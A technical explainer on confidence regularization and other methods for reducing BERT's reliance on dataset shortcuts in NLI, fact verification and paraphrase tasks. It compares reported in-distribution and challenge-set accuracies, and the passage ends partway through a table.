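# Confidence regularization and the in-distribution cost of removing dataset shortcuts

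## Biased datasets, biased models and in-distribution accuracy

Confidence regularization is a technique for training text classifiers on datasets that contain shortcuts. A shortcut, or dataset bias, is a surface feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task in general. Methods that other researchers had published a year earlier made models less dependent on shortcuts, but often lowered accuracy on the original test data. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) proposed confidence regularization in response to this side effect.

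Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers fine-tune the pre-trained model by continuing its training on labelled examples of a single task. Fine-tuning reinforces reliance on any feature that helps distinguish the labels in those examples, even if it has little to do with meaning.

### Natural language inference and two of its shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading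 dock." The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because the premise does not give her motive. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the large inference datasets by reading a premise and making up one sentence for each label. The quickest way to write a contradiction is to negate something, so words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" became strong signs of contradiction. Purpose clauses became a sign of the neutral label. The instructions may have contributed, since the sample neutral hypothesis in the guidelines for SNLI, an early dataset of this kind, ended in "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On one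 test set of MNLI, a later and more varied dataset, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

Word overlap is the other relevant shortcut. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the correct label in MNLI is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. Even these exceptions do little to make a model learn word order, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model can label those pairs correctly with a second crude rule that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction.

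### Training sets and challenge sets

Researchers measure out-of-distribution accuracy on challenge sets, which are test sets built so that following a known shortcut gives wrong answers. Papers in this literature repeatedly use the same three training sets, each with one or two challenge sets.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, but the training data covers only five of them. The "matched" test set draws on those five genres, and the "mismatched" set draws on the other five (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both test sets in the same way, so both count as in-distribution data in this report.

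McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), one of two challenge sets for MNLI, to test whether models rely on the overlap shortcut. In a typical item, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor", which does not follow even though all its words appear in the premise. In other items, the hypothesis is a run of adjacent words or a complete clause from the premise. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". McCoy and colleagues generated all 30,000 pairs from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in such sentences. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. The models were almost always right when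 the answer was entailment, but they mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%.

Gururangan and colleagues made the MNLI hard subset to reduce the help that models get from the telltale words. They kept only the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three inference models they tested scored 77.0% on the whole matched test set, 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part.

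Gururangan and colleagues advise against using the same filter to remove easy examples from the training data, for two reasons. Removing every contradiction containing "no" would make that word a sign of the other two labels, which is a new shortcut. The easy examples also contain real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. The problem is the proportions of these examples, since no single one is wrong.

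*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fact verification dataset of the same name. The model receives a claim and a piece of evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT reaches 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against 33.3% for always predicting the majority label. Negations are again the cause. In the training claims, 83% of occurrences of "did not" go with the label "refutes", which reflects how annotators altered true claims to produce false ones.

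Their test set, FEVER-Symmetric, pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that supports it. The researchers wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Every claim now occurs once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. The first version has 956 pairs, and Utama and colleagues also report results on a second version. BERT's accuracy on supported and refuted claims fell from 86.2% on FEVER's own development data to 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

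Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labeled as duplicates (paraphrases) or not. Its shortcut is again word overlap. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases. To make PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), they used a program to swap words within sentences and asked people to judge the results. They wanted pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The part of PAWS that comes from QQP has 12,665 pairs, 677 of which form the usual test set. BERT scores about 91.3% on QQP but 32.2% on PAWS, well below chance, according to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019).

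### The biased model and the bias weight

To correct for a shortcut during training, researchers first need to know which training examples it solves. They identify these with a biased model, a weak model that predicts the label from shortcut features alone. For telltale words, this is a classifier that receives only the hypothesis, or only the claim in FEVER. For overlap, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a linear classifier with five features: whether the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, what percentage of them do, and the average and maximum distance in meaning, by a standard measure, between its words and their nearest counterparts in the premise. Utama and colleagues reuse nearly the same features for HANS and PAWS.

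For each training example $i$ the biased model gives a probability $b_{i,k}$ to every label $k$. The bias weight is the probability that it gives to the correct label $c$:

$$\beta_i = b_{i,c}$$

McCoy and colleagues give two pairs with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails it, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The two premises contain the same words, so all five overlap features have the same values and the biased model must assign the same probabilities to both pairs. If it assigns 0.9 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other labels, β is 0.9 for the first pair. If an annotator labelled the second pair a contradiction, its β is 0.05.

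The distribution of β differs greatly between datasets. Using overlap features, Utama and colleagues found a β above 0.8 for 53% of the training examples in QQP but only 12% in MNLI.

A high β is a reason to suspect an example, but it does not prove that anything is wrong with it. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) point out that the words of a sentence carry part of its meaning even without their order, so a word-based classifier owes some of its success to legitimate evidence. They attribute the problem to the relation between features and labels, which fails to carry over to new data, and not to the features themselves. This is also why they reject the simplest fix, deleting the suspect features from the text, since removing a word such as "not" changes what a sentence means.

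### Example reweighting and the product of experts

Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_{i,c}$, where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the main model, the one researchers intend to use, gives to the correct label. Example reweighting multiplies this loss by a factor that falls as β rises. Clark and colleagues used 1 − β as a baseline, and Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, adopt the same weight:

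$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -(1-\beta_i)\,\log p_{i,c}$$

The product of experts combines the two models during training. It multiplies their probabilities label by label, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and computes the loss on the result:

$$L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log \frac{p_{i,c}\, b_{i,c}}{\sum_k p_{i,k}\, b_{i,k}}$$

At test time, the main model makes predictions without the biased model. Three groups proposed this method at about the same time: Clark and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*.

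The case for it rests on a short derivation by Clark and colleagues. Split an example $x$ into its shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and assume that the two are independent once the label is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The biased model already supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, and the base rate $p(c)$ hardly matters when the labels are equally common, as in MNLI. If the product has to fit the training data, the main model must supply the remaining part, $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, a prediction that does not use the shortcut.

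The judge and actor pairs show how the two losses behave. If the main model gives each label a probability of one third, the ordinary loss is 1.10 on both pairs. On the first pair (β = 0.9), reweighting and the product of experts both cut the loss to about 0.11. On the second (β = 0.05), reweighting leaves it nearly unchanged at 1.04, while the product of experts raises it to 3.00. Both methods remove most of the training signal from examples where the shortcut gives the right label, and the product of experts also adds signal where the shortcut gives the wrong one.

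The independence assumption is often too strong, so Clark and colleagues added the learned-mixin, a product of experts in which the main model learns how much to rely on the biased model for each example. Confidence regularization keeps every example at full weight and uses the same β to soften the target probabilities from a previously trained teacher model.

### The in-distribution cost

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data that researchers collected in the same way as the training data. The in-distribution cost of a debiasing method is the difference

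$$\text{cost} = A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{debiased}}$$

where $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the in-distribution accuracy of the ordinarily trained model and $A_{\text{debiased}}$ that of the same model trained with the method. A negative cost is a gain.

Clark and colleagues call such a loss unsurprising because shortcuts help on in-distribution data, so a model that gives them up should do worse there. This can only be part of the explanation. Where a shortcut points to the right answer, so does the meaning of the sentences, and a model that had replaced the shortcut with better comprehension would still get those examples right. Utama and colleagues similarly argue that a model that improves for the right reasons should stay accurate on the examples the ordinary model already handled, including those with shortcuts. If it does not, the training may only have replaced one error with another.

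Challenge sets are narrow, so a model can score well on one by using a different shortcut. HANS comes from 30 templates, and FEVER-Symmetric leaves out one of FEVER's three labels. In PAWS, the clearest case, only 31.3% of the QQP pairs are paraphrases, so a program that labeled every high-overlap pair a non-paraphrase would be right about 69% of the time, more than twice BERT's score. The same rule would noticeably lower accuracy on the original QQP data, where most pairs with identical words are paraphrases. The original test sets cover far more kinds of sentence, so they are more likely to expose such a shortcut.

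Clark and colleagues observed this over-correction in a main model trained with a product of experts. They added an artificial token to the hypotheses in MNLI that usually gave away the label, and a second token that marked the cases where the first was random. The biased model had access only to the first token. When the second token marked the first as random, the main model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give about 33%. The main model had learned to use the second token to detect when the biased model would be unreliable, and to subtract the biased model's prediction from its own. It still made this subtraction at test time, when the biased model was removed, so it was systematically biased against the label indicated by the first token.

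## How much accuracy the earlier methods lost, and why

Utama and colleagues measured how much in-distribution accuracy the product of experts and the learned-mixin lost under equal conditions. They fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, five times for each setting and averaged the scores. Both methods used the same biased model for a given shortcut, so any difference in lost accuracy comes from how they use its predictions. The repeated runs matter because BERT models with nearly the same accuracy on MNLI can differ widely on HANS.

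### Results with a shared biased model

The in-distribution scores below come from the development sets, which are held-out data with public labels. The MNLI scores are from the matched set. Drops in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Training data and shortcut | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Cost | Challenge-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, word overlap | Ordinary training | 84.3 | | HANS 61.1 |
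| | Product of experts | 82.8 | 1.5 | HANS 69.2 |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.0 | 0.3 | HANS 64.9 |
| MNLI, hypothesis only | Ordinary training | 84.3 | | Hard subset 76.8 |
| | Product of experts | 83.5 | 0.8 | Hard subset 79.8 |
| | Learned-mixin | 80.5 | 3.8 | Hard subset 79.2 |
| FEVER, claim only | Ordinary training | 85.8 | | Symmetric 57.9 (v1), 64.4 (v2) |
| | Product of experts | 83.3 | 2.5 | Symmetric 61.7, 65.5 |
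| | Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 2.7 | Symmetric 60.4, 64.9 |
| | Bigram reweighting | 85.5 | 0.3 | Symmetric 61.7, 66.5 |

Using the product of experts to counter the word-overlap shortcut raised accuracy by 8.1 points on HANS and lowered it by 1.5 points on MNLI, or about 147 of the 9,815 pairs in the development set. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.3 points on MNLI, so this loss is unlikely to be noise. The HANS gain came almost entirely from two of the three kinds of item. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.3% where the hypothesis is a run of adjacent words from the premise, and from 57.9% to 69.6% where it is a complete clause from the premise. Accuracy hardly changed (72.4% to 72.9%) where the hypothesis only reuses words from the premise.

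Against the word-overlap shortcut, the learned-mixin lost almost no in-distribution accuracy, but it gained less than half as much on HANS as the product of experts, and its HANS scores varied by 2.4 points between runs. Against the hypothesis-only shortcut, it lost 3.8 points, nearly five times as much as the product of experts, and also did slightly worse on the hard subset. Neither method, therefore, consistently loses less accuracy than the other.

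On FEVER, both methods lost about 2.5 points of in-distribution accuracy. They gained 2.5 to 3.8 points on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and about one point or less on the second. Bigram reweighting, which Schuster and colleagues introduced together with the test set, did at least as well on both versions and lost only 0.3 points. It doesn't use a biased model. It finds the phrases in the claims that are most strongly associated with each label, then solves an optimization problem to weight the training examples so that these associations balance. Its result is early evidence that a given gain in robustness does not require a fixed loss of in-distribution accuracy.

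### Results in the original papers

The groups that proposed the product of experts reported very different costs. All the results in the next table are for BERT.

| Source | Training data and biased model | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | MNLI, word overlap | 84.2 | 83.0 | 1.3 |
| He and colleagues | MNLI, hypothesis only | 84.5 | 84.3 | 0.2 |
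| | MNLI, words of both sentences without order | 84.5 | 82.1 | 2.4 |
| | MNLI, handcrafted features | 84.5 | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | MNLI, word overlap | 84.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 |
| | MNLI (mismatched), hypothesis only | 84.5 | 84.9 | −0.3 |
| | FEVER, claim only | 86.0 | 86.5 | −0.5 |

He and colleagues tested three biased models, and the loss in in-distribution accuracy depended heavily on how well the biased model could predict the labels. By itself, the hypothesis-only model reached 52.5% accuracy on MNLI. The model that saw the words of both sentences reached 66.1%, and the one with handcrafted features, which included word overlap, negation and sentence length, reached 65.4%. Training with either of these two lost more than ten times as much accuracy as training with the hypothesis-only model. The handcrafted features brought the largest overall improvement on HANS.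 He and colleagues scored each HANS label by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For non-entailment, ordinary BERT scored between 0.4 and 11.9 on the three kinds of item, and BERT trained with the handcrafted features scored between 41.2 and 70.9.

Clark and colleagues found that plain example reweighting reached 83.5% on MNLI and 69.2% on HANS, better than the product of experts at 83.0% and 67.9%. Their learned-mixin kept the full MNLI accuracy (84.3%) but raised HANS only from 62.4% to 64.0%. Adding a penalty to discourage the main model from ignoring the biased one gave 84.0% and 66.2%. They chose the penalty's strength using HANS scores because no separate data was available, so that HANS figure is probably slightly too high. Utama and colleagues used the same penalty strength in their MNLI experiments.

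The product of experts does not always reduce in-distribution accuracy on FEVER. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained half a point with it, while Utama and colleagues lost 2.5 points with what is nominally the same method. Weaker debiasing cannot explain the difference, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also had the larger gain on FEVER-Symmetric, from 56.5% to 66.3%. The difference may come from when the biased model was trained. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained it at the same time as the main model, whereas Utama and colleagues trained it beforehand. An untrained biased model gives all labels similar probabilities, so a main model trained alongside it may begin with something close to ordinary training. This explanation is a guess, since neither paper tests it.

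Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also corrected for two shortcuts at once by multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of two biased models. The resulting model scored 84.4% on mismatched MNLI, 0.1 points below an ordinarily trained model. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.0% on HANS and from 77.6% to 78.6% on a hard subset of the development data.

A second method from the same paper shows the trade-off more directly. The debiased focal loss is a form of example reweighting with an adjustable strength $\gamma$:

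$$L = -(1-\beta_i)^{\gamma}\,\log p_{i,c}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is ordinary reweighting by 1 − β. With $\gamma = 2$, BERT scored 84.0% on MNLI and 69.3% on HANS. With $\gamma = 3$, which the researchers selected using HANS, it scored 82.8% and 72.0%. The stronger correction therefore raised HANS accuracy by another 2.7 points but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points. On FEVER, the same loss with $\gamma = 2$ reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 83.1%, although the product of experts did not reduce accuracy in the same experiment.

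Weaker main models lost much more accuracy than BERT. He and colleagues tested the Decomposable Attention model, an older network that compares words between the two sentences and ignores their order. With handcrafted features in the biased model, its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. ESIM, which reads words in order, fell from 78.1% to 68.9%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues observed the same pattern with InferSent, which also predates BERT. InferSent lost 4.1 points on mismatched MNLI, while BERT gained 0.3 in the same experiment.

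The earlier methods also lowered in-distribution scores in question answering. Clark and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and tested it on passages with a misleading extra sentence. The product of experts raised the F1 score on these passages from 42.5 to 47.2 but lowered it on the original data from 80.6 to 78.6. The learned-mixin with its penalty raised the score on the misleading passages to 51.8 but lowered the score on the original data to 75.9.

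### Lost training signal

Clark et al. and He et al. point out that the product of experts effectively shrinks the training set, because the main model has little left to learn from examples that the biased model already predicts well. He et al. give this as one reason for their own accuracy losses.

In an invented example, a training set with two labels has 100 sentence pairs with high word overlap, of which 90 are entailed and 10 are not. The biased model uses only the overlap, so it gives each of these pairs a 0.9 probability of entailment. β is then 0.9 for the 90 entailed pairs and 0.1 for the other 10.

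Example reweighting gives each entailed pair a weight of 0.1 and each of the others a weight of 0.9, so the total weight is 9 for each label (90 × 0.1 and 10 × 0.9). Overlap no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, which is the purpose of the method.

The price is a smaller effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one:

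$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(90 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.9)^2}{90 \times 0.1^2 + 10 \times 0.9^2} = \frac{18^2}{9} = 36$$

The 100 pairs now have an effective sample size of about 36, because half of the total weight is on only 10 of them. The formula describes the precision of simple averages, so it is only a rough guide to what happens in a neural network, but it shows why a stronger correction loses more accuracy. With the debiased focal loss at $\gamma = 2$, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, and the effective sample size falls to about 12. The total weights are then 0.9 for entailment and 8.1 for non-entailment, so high overlap becomes a sign of non-entailment, the opposite of the original shortcut.

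The product of experts has no explicit weights, but it reduces the training signal in much the same way. A model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes the scores according to the gradient of the loss, which for the product of experts is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{PoE}}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - y_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the combined probability that the two models give to label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with the main model's own probability in place of $q_k$.

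Suppose the main model in the toy set starts with a probability of 0.5 for each label. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.9, the same as the biased model's. The gradient for the entailment score has a size of 0.1 on an entailed pair and 0.9 on a pair that is not entailed, compared with 0.5 on both in ordinary training. The 90 entailed pairs therefore push the score up by a total of 9, and the 10 others push it down by 9. Individual pairs have the same one-to-nine ratio as in reweighting, so the effective sample size at this point is again 36.

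The gradient shrinks further as the main model improves. Once the main model also gives the correct label of an entailed pair a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is 0.988 and the gradient is 0.012, about an eighth of its size in ordinary training. He et al. show that the gradient reaches zero if the biased model is certain of the right answer. If the biased model gives all labels the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

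Models trained with the product of experts converged slowly, so He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four. The slow convergence is consistent with a weaker training signal. In a follow-up paper by Utama and colleagues, the product of experts lost a further 2.2 points on MNLI when used with a different biased model that flagged more examples.

He and colleagues also tried a more drastic version of reweighting, in which they deleted every training example that the biased model classified correctly. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 65.5% with the hypothesis-only model and to 51.7% with the handcrafted features. The smaller training set cannot be the only reason for such losses. When the biased model was the one that sees the words of both sentences, deletion reduced the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy to 26.8%, well below the 35.4% that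 comes from always choosing the most common label. A model that had only learned too little would do about as well as guessing. The lower score suggests that the model learned the reverse of the shortcut, because the shortcut was always wrong in the remaining examples.

He et al. ran a cleaner test by adding an artificial shortcut to SNLI. They put the name of a label in front of each hypothesis. The label was correct in a chosen share of the training examples and random in the rest, and it was always random in the test data. When that share was 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points compared with training on data without the shortcut. The product of experts with a hypothesis-only biased model lost at most about 5.

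For comparison, He and colleagues considered a biased model that sees only the added word. In this ideal case, the product of experts is equivalent to deleting the examples whose added word gives away the label and training normally on the rest. This was better than ordinary training throughout, but accuracy still fell when most examples contained the shortcut. The added word is unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, so the main model lost no useful evidence by ignoring it. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to having fewer training examples. The hypothesis-only biased model did worse than this ideal case because it also predicted labels from legitimate information in the hypothesis, which the main model then failed to learn fully.

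### Changed decisions

More training data would not recover all of the lost accuracy. The product of experts optimizes the combined prediction of two models, but only the main model is used at test time. Even a perfectly trained main model can therefore choose a label that is less likely to be correct on in-distribution data than another label. He et al. also mention this reason, noting that their method assumes the test data differs from the training data and so does not optimize accuracy on the training distribution.

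Another invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a sentence pair has high overlap and that, given everything in the two sentences, its label is entailment with probability 0.6. Such uncertainty can come from ambiguous wording or from annotators who disagree. The biased model again gives entailment a probability of 0.9. If $t_k$ is the true probability of label $k$ given the whole input and $b_k$ is the biased model's probability, the combined prediction is correct when the main model gives

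$$p_k \;\propto\; \frac{t_k}{b_k}$$

For entailment this is 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67, and for non-entailment it is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. After rescaling, the ideal main model gives entailment a probability of 0.14, so it predicts non-entailment, and its expected accuracy on such pairs is 0.4. An ordinary model would predict entailment, with an expected accuracy of 0.6.

This prediction is reasonable for data in which overlap carries no information about the label. If the labels are equally common and the independence assumption behind the product of experts holds, this pair's probability of entailment on such data is 0.14, so predicting non-entailment would be right 86% of the time. The same prediction lowers accuracy on MNLI but helps on a challenge set.

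With two labels, the ideal main model predicts entailment only if the true probability of entailment is higher than the biased model's estimate. If that estimate is 0.9, the prediction switches to non-entailment for all pairs with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The prediction doesn't change for pairs with a clear answer. At a true probability of 0.95, for example, the main model still gives entailment a probability of 0.68.

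With two labels, example reweighting has the same effect as the product of experts. Its ideal model gives each label a probability proportional to $t_k(1-b_k)$, so the 0.6 pair again receives 0.14. With three labels, the methods differ. Suppose that the biased model gives 0.9 to entailment and 0.05 each to neutral and contradiction. In the product of experts, the main model predicts entailment only if entailment is at least 18 times as likely as either alternative. With reweighting, 9.5 times is enough. This may be one reason why, in experiments with a biased model of this form, Clark and colleagues found that reweighting lost 0.7 points on MNLI and the product of experts lost 1.3. The researchers also noticed large differences between runs, so the gap could partly be chance.

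The rule also helps explain why weak models lose so much more than BERT. A weak model is unsure about many pairs that a better model classifies confidently, so more of its decisions are close enough to the boundary to change. The Decomposable Attention model is an extreme case because, as He and colleagues point out, it is essentially a model of unordered words. When the biased model already used the words of both sentences, the main model had almost no other evidence to rely on, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.3%.

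Clark and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it stops using a useful but meaningless feature. They added a token to the hypotheses in MNLI that matched the label 80% of the time in the training data. An older recurrent network scored 86.5% on test data with the same pattern and 69.4% when the token was random. When they trained the network with random tokens from the start, it scored 78.9%, so about 7.6 points of its in-distribution accuracy came from the token. The product of experts scored 81.3% on data with the pattern and 76.3% with random tokens, so it had given up most, but not all, of the token's benefit. The ordinary model could gain its extra accuracy without better reading comprehension, but a model that ignores the token can recover that accuracy only by getting better at the task itself.

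The learned-mixin can change even more decisions, depending on how heavily it relies on the biased model. It raises the biased model's probabilities to a power $g$, which the main model computes for each example $x_i$:

$$\hat{p}_{i,k} \;\propto\; p_{i,k}\; b_{i,k}^{\,g(x_i)}$$

With $g = 1$ this is the product of experts, and with $g = 0$ it is ordinary training. Varying $g$ between examples can help. In the experiment where a second token marked when the first was random, the learned-mixin set $g$ to almost zero for the random cases and to about 1.9 for the others. The main model then gave an average probability of 34.5% to the label indicated by a random token, close to the unbiased 33%.

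However, the main model can also set $g$ close to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of the biased part of the prediction. Entropy is highest when all labels have the same probability, so the penalty favours larger values of $g$, which make the biased part more extreme. For the 0.6 pair, $g = 2$ reduces the ideal main model's probability of entailment from 0.14 to about 0.02. The true probability would now have to exceed 0.988 for the main model to predict entailment.

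On SQuAD, the penalty raised the average $g$ on one set of misleading passages from 0.13 to 5.16, and the loss of F1 on the original data rose from 0.2 to 4.7 points. The average $g$ was high partly because the biased model for this task was very weak and its predictions needed strong scaling. A similar effect could explain why the learned-mixin lost 3.8 points when Utama and colleagues used it against the hypothesis-only shortcut. Clark and colleagues had chosen the penalty for word overlap, and it may have been too strong for a different biased model. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without the values of $g$ from that experiment. In any case, the loss was measured at one untuned setting, so it is weak evidence of the best the method can do.

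### Adding the biased model back

Utama and colleagues trained a product-of-experts model on MNLI to reduce its reliance on word overlap. They found that it lost in-distribution accuracy mostly on biased examples, the ones that the biased model can solve. When they combined the main model with the biased model at test time, as in training, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but the HANS score fell back to BERT's poor level. They give no figures for either result.

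The published scores for the hypothesis-only shortcut show roughly where the losses fall. The hard subset makes up a little under half of the test data. Averaged over the matched and mismatched test sets, ordinary BERT scored 84.0% overall and 76.4% on the hard subset, which implies about 91% on the remaining, easy examples. The product of experts scored 83.5% overall and 79.3% on the hard subset, which implies about 87% on the easy examples. The learned-mixin scored 80.0% overall and 78.7% on the hard subset, which implies about 81% on the easy examples.

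Both methods thus gained accuracy on hard examples but lost more on easy ones, where the shortcut gives the right answer. The learned-mixin was barely more accurate on easy examples than on hard ones. The MNLI evaluation site limits submissions, so these test scores come from a single run per method and are noisier than the development scores. For instance, the product of experts scored 0.8 points above ordinary BERT on the mismatched test set but 0.9 points below it on the mismatched development set.

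Utama and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing training signal on biased examples. The main model learns little about how to solve them, so it does badly on them when used alone. But changed decisions would produce the same pattern, because they also occur where the biased model is confident, and restoring the biased model reverses them exactly. In the 0.6 pair, multiplying the main model's 0.14 and 0.86 by the biased model's 0.9 and 0.1 and rescaling gives 0.6 for entailment again.

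The recovery on MNLI is evidence against one version of the first explanation, that the smaller effective sample made the main model worse at the task in general. If it had, the main model would also make more mistakes on examples without the shortcut. The biased model could not correct those mistakes, so the combined accuracy should stay below that of ordinary BERT. The biased model seems able to supply most of what the main model is missing. The main model may still lack real inference skills, because when the biased model gets the right answer from word overlap, the combined accuracy doesn't reveal that the main model has not learned to find it from the meaning.

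Separating the two causes would require looking at biased examples with a clear answer. A well-trained main model should get these right even without the shortcut, so errors on them would suggest lost training signal. Errors on ambiguous examples could come from changed decisions, and a stronger signal would not necessarily remove them. Keeping all examples in training to recover the lost accuracy can help the main model learn from them, but if the model still has to ignore overlap, some of its in-distribution decisions will still differ from those of an ordinary model.

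## How confidence regularization works

Confidence regularization uses β to change each example's target, the label probabilities that the main model is trained to give. Utama and colleagues observed that neural networks tend to be overconfident. If a model is trained to be nearly certain about sentence pairs with high word overlap, it can easily become so by relying on the overlap. They expected a model to rely on the overlap less if the targets for such pairs were less certain.

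The targets come from knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. These probabilities contain more information than a single label. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW. A network that gives "Audi" a probability of 10⁻³ and "carrot" 10⁻⁹ has learned something about cars that the label "BMW" does not contain.

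### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Train the biased model and record β for each training example.
2. Fine-tune the teacher on the same dataset in the ordinary way.
3. Run the teacher on every training example and flatten its probabilities, more strongly the higher β is.
4. Fine-tune a fresh student of the same size on the flattened probabilities.

If the teacher gives label $j$ of example $i$ the probability $\hat{p}_{i,j}$, the target is

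$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\hat{p}_{i,j}^{\;1-\beta_i}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_{i,k}^{\;1-\beta_i}}$$

With β = 0, the teacher's probabilities stay as they are. As β approaches 1, all labels approach the same probability. The student then minimizes the cross-entropy between these targets and its own probabilities $p_{i,j}$:

$$L = -\sum_j s_{i,j}\,\log p_{i,j}$$

The original label does not appear in this loss. It affects the student only through β and through the teacher's own training.

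Utama and colleagues use BERT-base for both teacher and student, and much smaller models as the biased models. The biased model for word overlap is a simple nonlinear classifier on the handcrafted features. The one for FEVER is a similar classifier on a single vector that summarizes the words of the claim. The one for the hypothesis-only shortcut in MNLI is a small recurrent network that takes the hypothesis as input.

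The method requires three trained models, while the product of experts needs two. Since the biased model is small, the main extra computation is fine-tuning BERT a second time. Utama and colleagues compute the targets once, before training the student, so the teacher and the biased model do not have to run alongside it. The student may need longer training. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022), a study of pruned BERT models, used the same formula and trained for five passes through MNLI with confidence regularization, compared with three for ordinary training and example reweighting.

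The scaling has no hyperparameter that researchers must tune by trial, whereas the learned-mixin requires them to choose a penalty strength. Utama and colleagues consider this an advantage because most challenge sets have no separate development data for tuning. Researchers' choices still affect the scaling, because the design and training of the biased model determine β, which determines how much the targets change.

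### A separate temperature for each example

The scaling formula is a familiar operation in another form. A model turns the raw score $z_j$ of each label into a probability proportional to $e^{z_j}$, a step called softmax. Raising these probabilities to the power 1 − β is the same as dividing the scores by a number $T$:

$$\hat{p}_{i,j}^{\;1-\beta_i} \;\propto\; e^{(1-\beta_i)\,z_{i,j}} = e^{z_{i,j}/T_i}, \qquad T_i = \frac{1}{1-\beta_i}$$

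$T$ is the softmax temperature. Researchers usually choose one temperature for a whole dataset, whereas confidence regularization sets a different one for each example. The table shows how a teacher's output of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 changes. Entropy measures the uncertainty of the whole distribution, and its maximum for three labels is 1.10.

| β | Temperature | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entropy |
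|---|---|---|---|---|---|
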